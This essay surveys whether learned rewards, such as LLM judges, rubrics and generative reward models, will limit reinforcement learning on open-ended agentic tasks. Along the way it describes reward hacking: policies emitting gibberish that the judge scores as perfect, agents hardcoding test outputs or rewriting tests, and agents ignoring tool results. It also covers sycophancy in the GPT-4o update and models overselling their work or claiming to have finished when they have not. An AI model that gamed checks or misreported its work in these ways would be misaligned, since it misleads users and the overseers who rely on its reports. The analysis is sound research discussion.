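# Will learned rewards become the bottleneck as reinforcement learning moves to open-ended agentic tasks?

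## How models are trained on judged rewards, and what a bottleneck would mean

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

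AI companies would like the same gains in research, writing, advice and projects that run for days. No program can check whether an essay is good or a research plan is sensible, so the score has to come from a model's judgment. A model in training can learn to raise that score without doing better work. Some people in the field expect this to slow progress more and more as training moves into open-ended work. Others expect better judges and more explicit grading criteria to keep pace. A third group thinks the limit is computing power, the supply of training tasks, or the simulated workplaces where agents practise.

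### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a task, including any use of tools, is called a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one large training run. At each step, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a set of rules scored the 512 answers, and the algorithm used the scores to update the policy. Over 10,400 steps, the share of problems the policy solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rules checked the final answer and its format, but not the quality of the reasoning.

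The update rule in that run was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect on a task. GRPO does without it and compares each rollout with its siblings:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the score of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rollouts on the same task. Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts give the right answer and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each right rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one rollout is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard task. If all 16 score the same, every advantage is zero and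 the policy learns nothing from the task. Two further terms keep each update small and penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference version of itself.

This calculation causes few problems with an answer key, but with a judge it can magnify small biases. Subtracting the mean makes a uniformly generous judge harmless, since adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, enlarges small differences. If a judge gives 16 essays scores between 0.70 and 0.74, those differences affect training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers in mathematics. If they come from a mild preference for longer essays, the policy learns to write longer essays. Some later variants drop the division, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of reward errors. In the basic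 form of GRPO, every word of a rollout also shares one advantage, even when the rollout runs to tens of thousands of words. Nothing in the formula measures whether a score is correct, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including its mistakes.

### Where the score comes from

A verifier is a mechanical check of success, such as an answer key or a suite of software tests. A learned reward is any reward scored by a trained model. Verifiers can also be wrong. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Such a checker withholds some deserved credit, but it usually gives the policy little chance to earn undeserved credit. Incomplete software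 tests can let the policy pass without solving the task.

DeepSeek-AI did not use learned rewards in its mathematics and coding runs because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. It had no verifier for general requests, so it trained a preference reward model, which learns from comparisons between answers to output a single score. The 66,000 comparisons came from another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers, because reward models of this kind tend to score longer answers higher even when they are no better.

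A judge is a general language model that follows written instructions to score an answer, say from 1 to 10. Some judges write out their reasoning first. A judge needs no training set of comparisons, and its operator can change the scoring standard by editing the instructions.

A rubric splits the judgment into a list of weighted criteria for one task, and a judge marks each as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer, with labels from "Essential" down to "Optional" and a separate one for pitfalls. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. They point out that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. A rubric can therefore be as objective as a verifier or as subjective as a judge's overall impression,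 depending on its criteria.

### Proxy and gold

A telephone helpline manager who wants callers' problems solved but cannot listen to every call might pay staff a bonus for calls closed per hour. At first callers benefit, because staff learn the common answers and stop rambling. When these easy improvements run out, staff discover that they can also close a difficult call by transferring the caller or hanging up. Calls closed per hour keep rising while fewer problems get solved.

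Calls per hour is the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. Solved problems are the gold reward, the quality we actually want or the best available stand-in for it. The proxy–gold gap is the part of a gain in proxy reward that is not matched by a gain in gold reward. Hanging up is reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task as intended. Overoptimization occurs in the months when the bonus figures still improve but the service no longer does.

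Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern in language models. Human ratings cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model to supply the gold reward instead. Smaller reward models, trained on its preferences, served as proxies. As KL divergence increases, the gold and proxy rewards start at the same value and rise together. The gold reward then rises more slowly, flattens and falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to these curves that predict how high the gold reward peaks for a proxy of a given size.

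The gap between the proxy and gold rewards is separate from the downturn in the gold reward. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, answers with high proxy scores will be partly good and partly lucky, so their gold reward will fall short of their proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold reward would still keep rising. Their gold curves fell, so either the noise did not meet those assumptions or the policy had moved towards answers that the proxy systematically overrates. An exploitable error is a mistake by the judge that the policy can learn to trigger.

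DeepSeek-AI ran into this problem while training a production model. When it trained on its preference reward model, the reward rose while the policy's score on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This is a warning sign of overoptimization but not a clean measurement of it, because the reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness, and programming contests test something else. The company still limited the preference reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

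### What a program can still check in open-ended work

Whether a task has a verifier is partly a matter of degree. A math answer key accepts a correct answer even when the policy reached it by faulty steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds criteria to penalize such steps. Conversely, most open-ended tasks include some part that can be checked mechanically.

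A program can check some requirements of a writing task, such as a length of 800 words, three named sources and no bullet points. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) runs Python code on constraints like these and relies on reasoning for the rest. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates verifiable criteria from "fuzzy" ones within the rubric. The judge must extract a value that a rule can compare for a verifiable criterion, but awards credit directly for a fuzzy one. Whether the piece is worth reading is a fuzzy criterion.

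In research tasks, facts and citations are the easiest part to judge. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores research reports on factual criteria, each with supporting evidence attached, and on logical criteria such as comparison and synthesis. A language model does the scoring, so "checkable" here means only that the judge has something to compare the report with. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, separates two requirements: the reward must reflect what the agent actually did, and the evidence behind it must be sound and current. If only the first is met, an agent that accurately logs a search through old pages can still earn reward for an outdated fact. Neither requirement covers whether the study was worth doing.

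Advice contains checkable facts too, and sometimes one of them is that the answer is unknown. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) builds questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. In one, medical excerpts report no trials on preventing an infection. An answer that puts the chance of prevention at zero is invalid, because a lack of evidence does not show that the chance is zero. A check against the excerpts can catch this error. It is harder to judge whether the advice is complete enough and suits the person asking.

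Long projects leave the most evidence, but they are also where it is least clear how to use that evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) calls many of them "semi-verifiable" because the proof of success is scattered across files, system settings and the record of the agent's actions, and a judge may miss it or accept the agent's own claim that the job is done. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), the specifications for large software projects leave so many details open that no test suite written in advance can cover them. The Qwen Team develops models for the Chinese company Alibaba, so it is describing a problem in its own training.

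### What would count as a bottleneck

The reward is the bottleneck if spending a fixed sum of money on improving it would raise gold quality more than spending the same sum on more compute, on more and better training tasks, or on environments, the simulated computers and workplaces in which agents practise. People often call the reward a bottleneck when they mean only that reward hacking happens. But hacking can be common without doing much harm, and a policy that never hacks may be stuck because its judge cannot tell good work from very good work.

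The rivals on that list are real ones. DeepSeek-AI credited its results to hard questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient compute, and any of these can run short. It also reported that it had done little large-scale training on software engineering, because evaluating each attempt took too long. The reward there could be perfectly trustworthy and the limit would remain. (Whether slow tests count as a cost of the reward or of the environment is bookkeeping, but anyone running the comparison has to settle it beforehand.)

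Some published results come close to the test. Gupta and Joshi report that using a model to supply the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, even though the model was far more accurate than a rule-based checker at recognizing correct answers. Combining rules with a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. The choice of judge mattered a great deal on a coding task, where the best reward reached was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. All these tasks have checkable answers, so a better reward has less left to add than it might in open-ended work. Applying the definition also requires knowing how much the policy would have improved if the developers had simply trained for 25.7% longer, which the survey doesn't report.

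A reward can be the bottleneck in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

An **early peak** means that gold quality stops rising after a modest amount of training, so more compute doesn't help until somebody improves the reward. As a rough illustration, DeepSeek trained one model for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards and its successor for 400 steps on a preference reward. To show an early peak, an experimenter has to plot the gold reward during training and find where it peaks. The peak must also come at a quality low enough to matter, since peaking at the level of a good professional is less of a limitation than peaking at a mediocre level.

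One possible bottleneck is a rising price. Quality keeps improving as long as somebody keeps improving the reward, but each round costs more than the last, until the money would do more good elsewhere. The Qwen Team argues that a training reward should be cheap to produce in bulk, faithful to what the user wants and hard to game, and that most existing rewards manage only two of these. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game but check only a small part of what the user meant. Model judges are cheap and faithful but can be gamed. Expert review is faithful and hard to game but does not scale. DeepSeek's 10,400 steps of 512 answers come to about 5.3 million answers. At ten minutes each, experts would need around 440 working years to read them all. Evidence for this kind of bottleneck would be a series of costs and gains over several rounds of improvement.

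Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can tell whether it is rising or falling. The final stage of DeepSeek's training, which included the 400 steps on a preference reward, raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. But GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, so the evidence that the learned reward worked is itself a model's judgment. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced answers that the gold judge also overrated. Outsiders are in a worse position. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that research agents typically come without a runnable copy of the reward that trained them, so nobody else can check whether that reward tracked actual quality.

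The lack of a trustworthy gold reward is the awkward case, because the tests for the other two depend on having one. Without it, we can't plot the curve to look for a peak or measure the gain to compare with the price. The most direct remedy is an expert-graded evaluation, in which professionals grade work of the kind they do themselves. This is far too slow for training, but measurement needs many fewer gradings. A few hundred careful ones at intervals during a run might be enough to show whether quality is rising or falling.

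## The case that the gap between judged and real quality will widen

A judge can grade a fixed stack of essays well and still make a poor training target, because the policy keeps changing in response to its scores. People who expect learned rewards to hold back progress start from this difference. Their argument runs:

1. A judged reward is an imperfect proxy. It gives some bad work high scores.
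2. The harder training pushes on a proxy, the more of this overrated work the policy finds.
3. Open-ended tasks have weaker proxies than mathematics or programming, because the judge has less to check the work against.
4. Training on agentic tasks adds optimization, and it gives the policy new ways to earn reward it doesn't deserve.
5. So the gap between judged and real quality grows as training moves into open-ended agentic work.

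Both sides mostly accept the first two premises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect, and both DeepSeek-AI and the Qwen Team treat learned rewards as open to gaming. The premise about open-ended tasks describes today's rewards fairly well, but critics think rubrics and better use of evidence can change that.

The conclusion that the gap will widen follows only if judges improve more slowly than the policies they score. Most of the dispute is about this assumption, which is missing from the list. If a lab replaces its judge with a better one every few months, the judge improves while the optimization pressure on it grows, and the premises don't establish which happens faster.

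The gap can also widen while real quality keeps improving, so a growing gap alone doesn't make the reward the bottleneck. Suppose judged quality has risen by 10 points and real quality by 6, and that after more training the total gains are 20 and 9. The gap has grown from 4 points to 11, but the work has still improved.

### Training against a judge

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that anyone who trains a model against an LLM judge is "almost guaranteed" to find adversarial examples for the judge. These are answers that are obviously wrong to a person but that the judge rates as excellent. Judges have billions of parameters, and training pushes the model being trained towards answers unlike any the judge has seen. Karpathy thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

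He described one run in which a judge scored a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The researchers read the solutions and found that each began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". That string had never appeared in the judge's training, and the judge gave it full marks.

This is an anecdote from memory, without the judge's name or the run's settings. The step counts are also rough. DeepSeek-AI's 400 steps with a preference reward still produced a usable model, and a step is not a fixed amount of optimization, which is one reason to plot results against KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did. The failure was also easy to catch because anyone who opened the file could see the nonsense, whereas an overrated research plan may look just like a good one.

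### Reward hacking as compression

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, offer a general explanation that they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from an answer depends on many features at once, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. If z stands for all of these features, the real objective is some function of them:

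r* = f(z)

Training uses an evaluator, which maps the same features to a score:

e = C(z)

C is a lossy compression, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Under GRPO, two answers to the same question with the same score also have the same advantage, so training gives more total reinforcement to whichever kind the policy already produces more often. Fabricated proofs will therefore become more common during training if they are easier to produce than valid ones.

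Wang and colleagues name three forces behind reward hacking. Compression creates blind spots, optimization drives the policy into them, and the policy and evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that can preserve the blind spots. They sort the resulting hacks into four levels:

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to accompany high scores | Padding, flattery, heavy formatting |
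| Representation | Different ways of working that earn the same score | A guessed answer with invented reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the particular judge | Text designed to trigger the judge's approval |
| Environment | The tests, tools and logs behind the score | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

They present the levels as an escalation, in which more capable policies move from exploiting surface features towards exploiting the environment. Some of that order probably reflects what a policy has access to more than how capable it is, since a policy that can only write text cannot rewrite a test.

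The hypothesis is better at explaining why reward hacking happens than at predicting how much of it will happen. A mathematics answer key reduces a whole solution to a single right-or-wrong mark, which is more compression than a judge applies with a 20-item rubric. Yet DeepSeek-AI's long training run against answer keys did make its policy better at mathematics. So the amount of compression can't determine how fast the gap grows. It matters more whether the policy can find bad work that scores well, and whether producing it is easier than doing the task.

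Wang and colleagues would reply that answer keys also leave a gap between judged and real quality, because they reward correct answers that rest on fabricated reasoning. That flaw may be tolerable in a mathematics competition, but it would be serious in a research report, where much of the value to the reader is in the reasoning.

### Why open-ended and agentic work might be harder

Karpathy also argued, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, that the best predictor of progress on a task is whether a model can practise it. Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automated process can score each one. Fixing a software bug often meets all three conditions, but advising someone on a new business meets none very well, because the model can't restart the business and the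 result may take years.

This would explain why coding has moved faster than writing, but Karpathy gives another reason. In remarks from April 2026 quoted by Willison (2026), he pointed out that coding is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put most of their people on it. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), an interview at the investment firm's conference that month, he summed up the pattern as "verifiable" plus "labs care". He gave the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, and attributed much of the improvement to someone at OpenAI adding a lot of chess data to the training set. Writing may therefore lag partly because companies have worked on it less, so we can't judge how bad the rewards are from the lag alone.

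In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes the lag as a heavy user sees it. He finds that models "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't evaluate. He also says they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks or ones that are hard to check by program. Training that rewards the appearance of success would produce this behaviour, but a shortage of training on such tasks might too, and Greenblatt suspects that the lack of effort and the overselling have partly separate causes. His account is one person's experience and includes no measurement of the rewards.

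The case about agents depends partly on how long their tasks are. Karpathy complained to Patel that reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt gets only a single score. The longer the task, the less one can learn from that score about any one decision, so developers have good reason to score the intermediate steps too. No answer key exists for half-finished work, and Karpathy said that many labs were trying LLM judges instead. Longer tasks can therefore increase the use of learned rewards even where a program can check the final result.

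Agents can also affect more of what determines their score. Wang and colleagues describe agents that call a search tool, ignore what it returns and answer from memory, which satisfies a reward for using the tool. Other agents write a test's expected outputs directly into their code. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training environments, and reward hacking was among the interviewees' main concerns. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which suggests that this kind of training will expand.

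The interviews support a weaker conclusion than the full argument, though. Builders said that preventing hacks takes extensive iteration, which implies that they can often prevent them if they put in the work. Further improvements therefore seem more likely to require increasing effort than to hit a hard limit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once released a model whose reward had gone wrong in roughly this way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

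OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

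Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, decided within days that this had been a mistake, and began a full rollback on 28 April.

The ratings came from people, so this isn't a case of a policy fooling a judge model. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. The case is more useful as a lesson about measurement. OpenAI's user trials also relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a preference for agreeable answers could raise both the trial results and the new reward. The people who warned of a problem had no scores to support them, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight than its numbers.

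### How firmly people hold the view

Karpathy's comments strongly support the claim that policies exploit judges, but he doesn't consistently endorse the whole argument. At the Sequoia event, six months after his interview with Patel, he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggested "a council of LLM judges", which he said would probably give something reasonable. This may be compatible with his claim about exploitation, since a council could work well enough in a short training run and fail in a long one, but he didn't say how long he expected it to work.

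Wang and colleagues take a firmer view, calling reward hacking an inevitable result of optimizing through an information bottleneck. They expect the risks to grow as models become more capable. Even so, much of their survey is about ways to reduce reward hacking, including updating the evaluator during training and checking an agent's individual steps.

Neither Karpathy's remarks on judges nor the compression hypothesis includes a date or a predicted size for the gap. The closest figure is Karpathy's limit of 10 or 20 steps, but he is describing training in general and doesn't predict how the limit will change. One testable forecast might be that, with the same judge, real quality peaks at a lower KL divergence as tasks get longer.

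### Whether developers can keep repairing the reward

The best objection is that developers have fixed the exploits they know about. They can train a judge on examples of "dhdhdhdh" scored at zero. DeepSeek-AI adjusted its training data to counter its reward model's bias towards length. OpenAI withdrew its update within days and began adding tests for sycophancy. If each new exploit takes only some engineering time to fix, the gap may keep reopening without growing large.

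Karpathy replied that retraining produces a new judge with its own adversarial examples, and he described the supply as infinite. But he also thought, though he wasn't sure, that repeated repairs would probably make the examples harder to find. This is a large concession, because a judge with errors is still useful in training if the policy can improve its work more easily than it can find the next error.

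Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers repeatedly retrained a reward model on fresh human feedback. This slowed overoptimization, but each round improved performance by less than the one before. They also warn that a policy and evaluator that learn only from each other can end up sharing the same mistakes, so training needs human judgments or some other outside check.

A stronger reply is that developers can only repair an exploit after someone notices it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay about supervising AI systems, argues that people can establish the truth and keep fixing what they find as long as they can read a transcript and tell whether something is wrong, but that they lose this ability once a system's work becomes too complex for them to follow. A record of successful repairs is therefore weak evidence about the errors that nobody has spotted.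 The researchers in Karpathy's story saw the problem as soon as they read the output, but OpenAI recognized the extent of its problem only after release.

According to the essay, current models probably haven't reached the point where people can no longer check their work. Open-ended work could run into trouble sooner because properly checking a long research project may take an expert weeks, and a developer who could in principle find an error may never pay anyone to look for it.

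## The case that judges and rubrics can carry training into open-ended work

An expert checking a long report must first work out what it should contain, then find what is wrong with it. Most of the first step needs doing only once per question, so if the expert writes down what a good report must include, a cheap judge can compare thousands of attempts with that list. People who expect learned rewards to keep pace mostly rely on some version of this, along with judges that reason before they score. They accept that judges make mistakes, but think developers can make the mistakes rare enough, and hard enough to trigger, that better work remains the easiest way for a policy to earn more reward.

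### From criteria to a reward

Someone has to write the criteria first. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 of them for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations. Doing the same for every training question would be expensive, so a language model usually writes the rubrics for training. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, gave the model a reference answer to draw on. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram male patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric awards 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and fewer for details such as showing the working. A judge with little medical knowledge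 could apply most of this rubric.

Without source material, a model that writes rubrics tends to fall back on criteria such as coherence and clarity, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In that paper, the model first searches for relevant facts, the constraints on a good answer and common ways of failing, then turns them into criteria. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, derives rubrics from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and lets the judge consult background material that the policy never sees.

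The judge then marks each criterion yes or no, or scores it on a finer scale. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* scores each criterion from 0 to 4, with instructions not to reward an answer that merely mentions related topics. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, so that the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

With yes-or-no marks, the reward is a fraction:

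reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of undesired criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

Every weight here counts as positive, including those of undesired criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also get positive weights, by rephrasing each pitfall as something to achieve, such as "the response avoids misinformation". They weight essential criteria at 1.0, pitfalls at 0.9, important criteria at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3.

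Suppose a rubric has criteria weighted +5, +3 and −2. An answer meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third, so it earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly credits it with the second, it earns 1.0.

Suppose the policy writes four answers that all deserve 0.7, and the judge makes this mistake on one of them. The rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.775 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. Under GRPO, the wrongly credited answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training pushes the policy quite hard towards one of four equally good answers. The effects of random mistakes will tend to cancel because the next mistake will favour some other answer, but they add up if the judge always gives extra credit for the same phrase.

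*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages would then be +0.225 and −0.075. The wrong answer still gets the higher advantage, but the effect of the mistake stays in proportion to the three points at stake.

Rubrics should also make such mistakes less common. "Does the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents?" is a narrower question than "How good is this answer out of ten?", and a wrong mark on a minor criterion moves the reward only a little. (Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel that second benefit.)

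### The Scale AI experiments

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026), Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. The team compared rubrics with a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without guidance, a judge that could also see the reference answer, and a fixed list of generic criteria used for every question.

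Showing the judge the whole rubric at once worked best, with relative gains over the unguided judge of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The generic list did poorly because it missed what each question required.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

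| Guidance for the judge during training | Score on the test conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from human experts | 34.8% |
| Rubric from a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone added about 8 points, a reference answer alone added about the same, and a rubric based on the reference added 12. So rubrics help partly by giving the judge information about the right answer. Much open-ended work has no reference answer, so the 32.0% result with a rubric alone is more relevant there, and it is still a large improvement on an unguided judge.

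Rubrics written by a model did about as well as rubrics written by experts, which also matters for cost. The two differed by one point, but I wouldn't treat that as a real difference, since what looks like the same recipe scored 37.2% in another of the team's comparisons.

 

In that comparison, dropping the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so the choice of weights may matter less than the list itself.

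The HealthBench gains could come partly from exploiting the judge, because GPT-4o mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench test. The two rewards weren't identical, though, since physicians wrote the test's criteria. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is cleaner evidence because that benchmark has an answer key. Similarly, the policy that Bhattarai and colleagues trained earned 71.7% of the available rubric reward on new tasks and also beat its starting model on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the training documents. Rubric training can evidently improve reasoning that the judge never graded, although these benchmarks cover questions with definite answers.

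Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly by pairing answers that practitioners had approved with altered versions and counting how often each judge scored the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved every judge they tried, and the smallest judges gained most. Policies trained with different judges also had closer scores with rubrics (0.250 to 0.279) than without them (0.220 to 0.254). If this holds more widely, a developer could use a small, cheap judge on millions of rollouts with little loss in quality.

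### Rubrics for working software

The Scale AI policies wrote single answers to questions. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied rubrics to a larger product, interactive web applications. Many programs can satisfy the same request, so there is no answer key, but a user can say what should happen after a click.

Their reward always scores a broken application below a working one, even if the broken one looks better. An application earns 0 if its format or source code is invalid and 0.1 if it fails to run. Only one that passes these checks is graded against the rubric, and it earns between 0.2 and 1.0 depending on which requirements it violates and how badly.

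The judge also identifies the code that probably caused each failure. When an answer's reward is below average, training penalizes that code three times as heavily as unrelated code. This partly addresses Karpathy's complaint that a long attempt yields only one score.

Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate of a 124-billion-parameter model, already trained on example web applications, by 14.4 points to 41.25% on MiniAppBench, a test of such applications. The model gained 4.48 points on a second benchmark. Web applications are a favourable case, though, because somebody could check most of the requirements by using the application. Business advice has no equivalent check.

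### Judges that reason before they score

A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees any answers. A generative reward model can instead write criteria as part of judging. It is a language model trained to write an assessment, from which a program extracts the score.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, one such judge from DeepSeek. Given a question and one or more answers, it writes the principles that matter for that question, critiques each answer against them, and scores it from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average on four sets of judging tests fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

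The team trained the judge by reinforcement learning. Preference data identified the best answer in each set, and the judge earned +1 if it gave that answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The preference labels act as an answer key, so a method that works in mathematics can also produce a better judge for essays. The judge can also learn any bias in the labels.

A developer can also improve the scores by running the judge repeatedly and adding up the results. Each run may produce different principles. One run gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10, while 32 runs give a total from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions. A second model, the meta reward model, can discard the half of the runs whose reasoning looks least reliable.

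| Runs of the judge | Average without the meta reward model | Average with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

On one of the benchmarks, 32 runs of this 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a single run of a 671-billion-parameter version. Developers can therefore gain some accuracy by using more computing power instead of collecting new human labels. But the gains shrink quickly. Going from 8 runs to 32 takes four times as much computing power and adds less than a point.

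Other results in the same work are less encouraging. On tests with verifiable answers, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 at best, while a conventional preference reward model built on the same base scored 66.7. Long reasoning also doesn't automatically make a model a good judge. On a 300-question sample, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and excels at mathematics, was a worse judge than a 236-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned for judging.

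Liu and colleagues measured DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on fixed sets of answers and left training a policy against it to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether written reasoning makes a judge harder to game. Testing that requires experiments in which the policy adapts to the judge.

### A model that judges its own answers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, using both rubrics and the model's judgments of its own work. The model's launch page describes a training system meant to go beyond verifiable rewards to tasks usually considered non-verifiable, such as writing a research report.

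For such tasks, K2 writes several answers, then acts as its own critic and compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The critic's ranking supplies the reward. Some rubrics express general values for the assistant, others target known forms of reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote more for particular kinds of request.

The critic may miss the same errors as the policy. To address this, Moonshot keeps training the critic on tasks that have a verifier. As the policy attempts mathematics or coding problems, the critic learns from those attempts and their known results, so its training examples come from the current policy. Moonshot expects the critic's skill at judging this work to carry over to essays and advice.

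If the judge's skill does carry over to open-ended work, the judge improves alongside the policy rather than falling behind, as the pessimists assume. But that transfer is uncertain, because recognizing a faulty proof and recognizing a shallow essay may be rather different skills. Better writing from K2 overall wouldn't show that the skill carried over, because Moonshot changed much else at the same time.

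Moonshot also applies rubrics to tool use, but more cautiously. A judge checks simulated attempts against a rubric for each task, and the company keeps the successful ones as training data. A policy that learns from these filtered attempts has less opportunity to adapt to the judge than one that receives a new score at every step.

### What developers report using in released models

DeepSeek's reports show judged rewards taking on a larger role. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. V3 scored 87.0 on RewardBench, a test of judges, and 89.6 when it voted six times.

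R1 used a preference reward only in its last 400 training steps. The V3.2 report of December 2025 describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning on a single mixture of reasoning, agentic and general tasks. Rules score the reasoning and agentic tasks, while a generative reward model scores the general ones, using a separate rubric for each prompt. Optimists can fairly point out that a major developer no longer confines judged rewards to a short final stage. The step counts aren't directly comparable, however, because the rule-based tasks may have helped to stabilize the policy, and we can't tell from the total how strongly training optimized against the judge.

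DeepSeek still relied on mechanical checks for most agentic work. V3.2's training included 24,667 coding tasks and 50,275 search tasks. For search, the company built questions with verified answers, then added requests from its helpfulness data and had a generative reward model score the responses against rubrics. It wanted responses to be both factually reliable and useful, but only the facts could be checked against verified answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites separate work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

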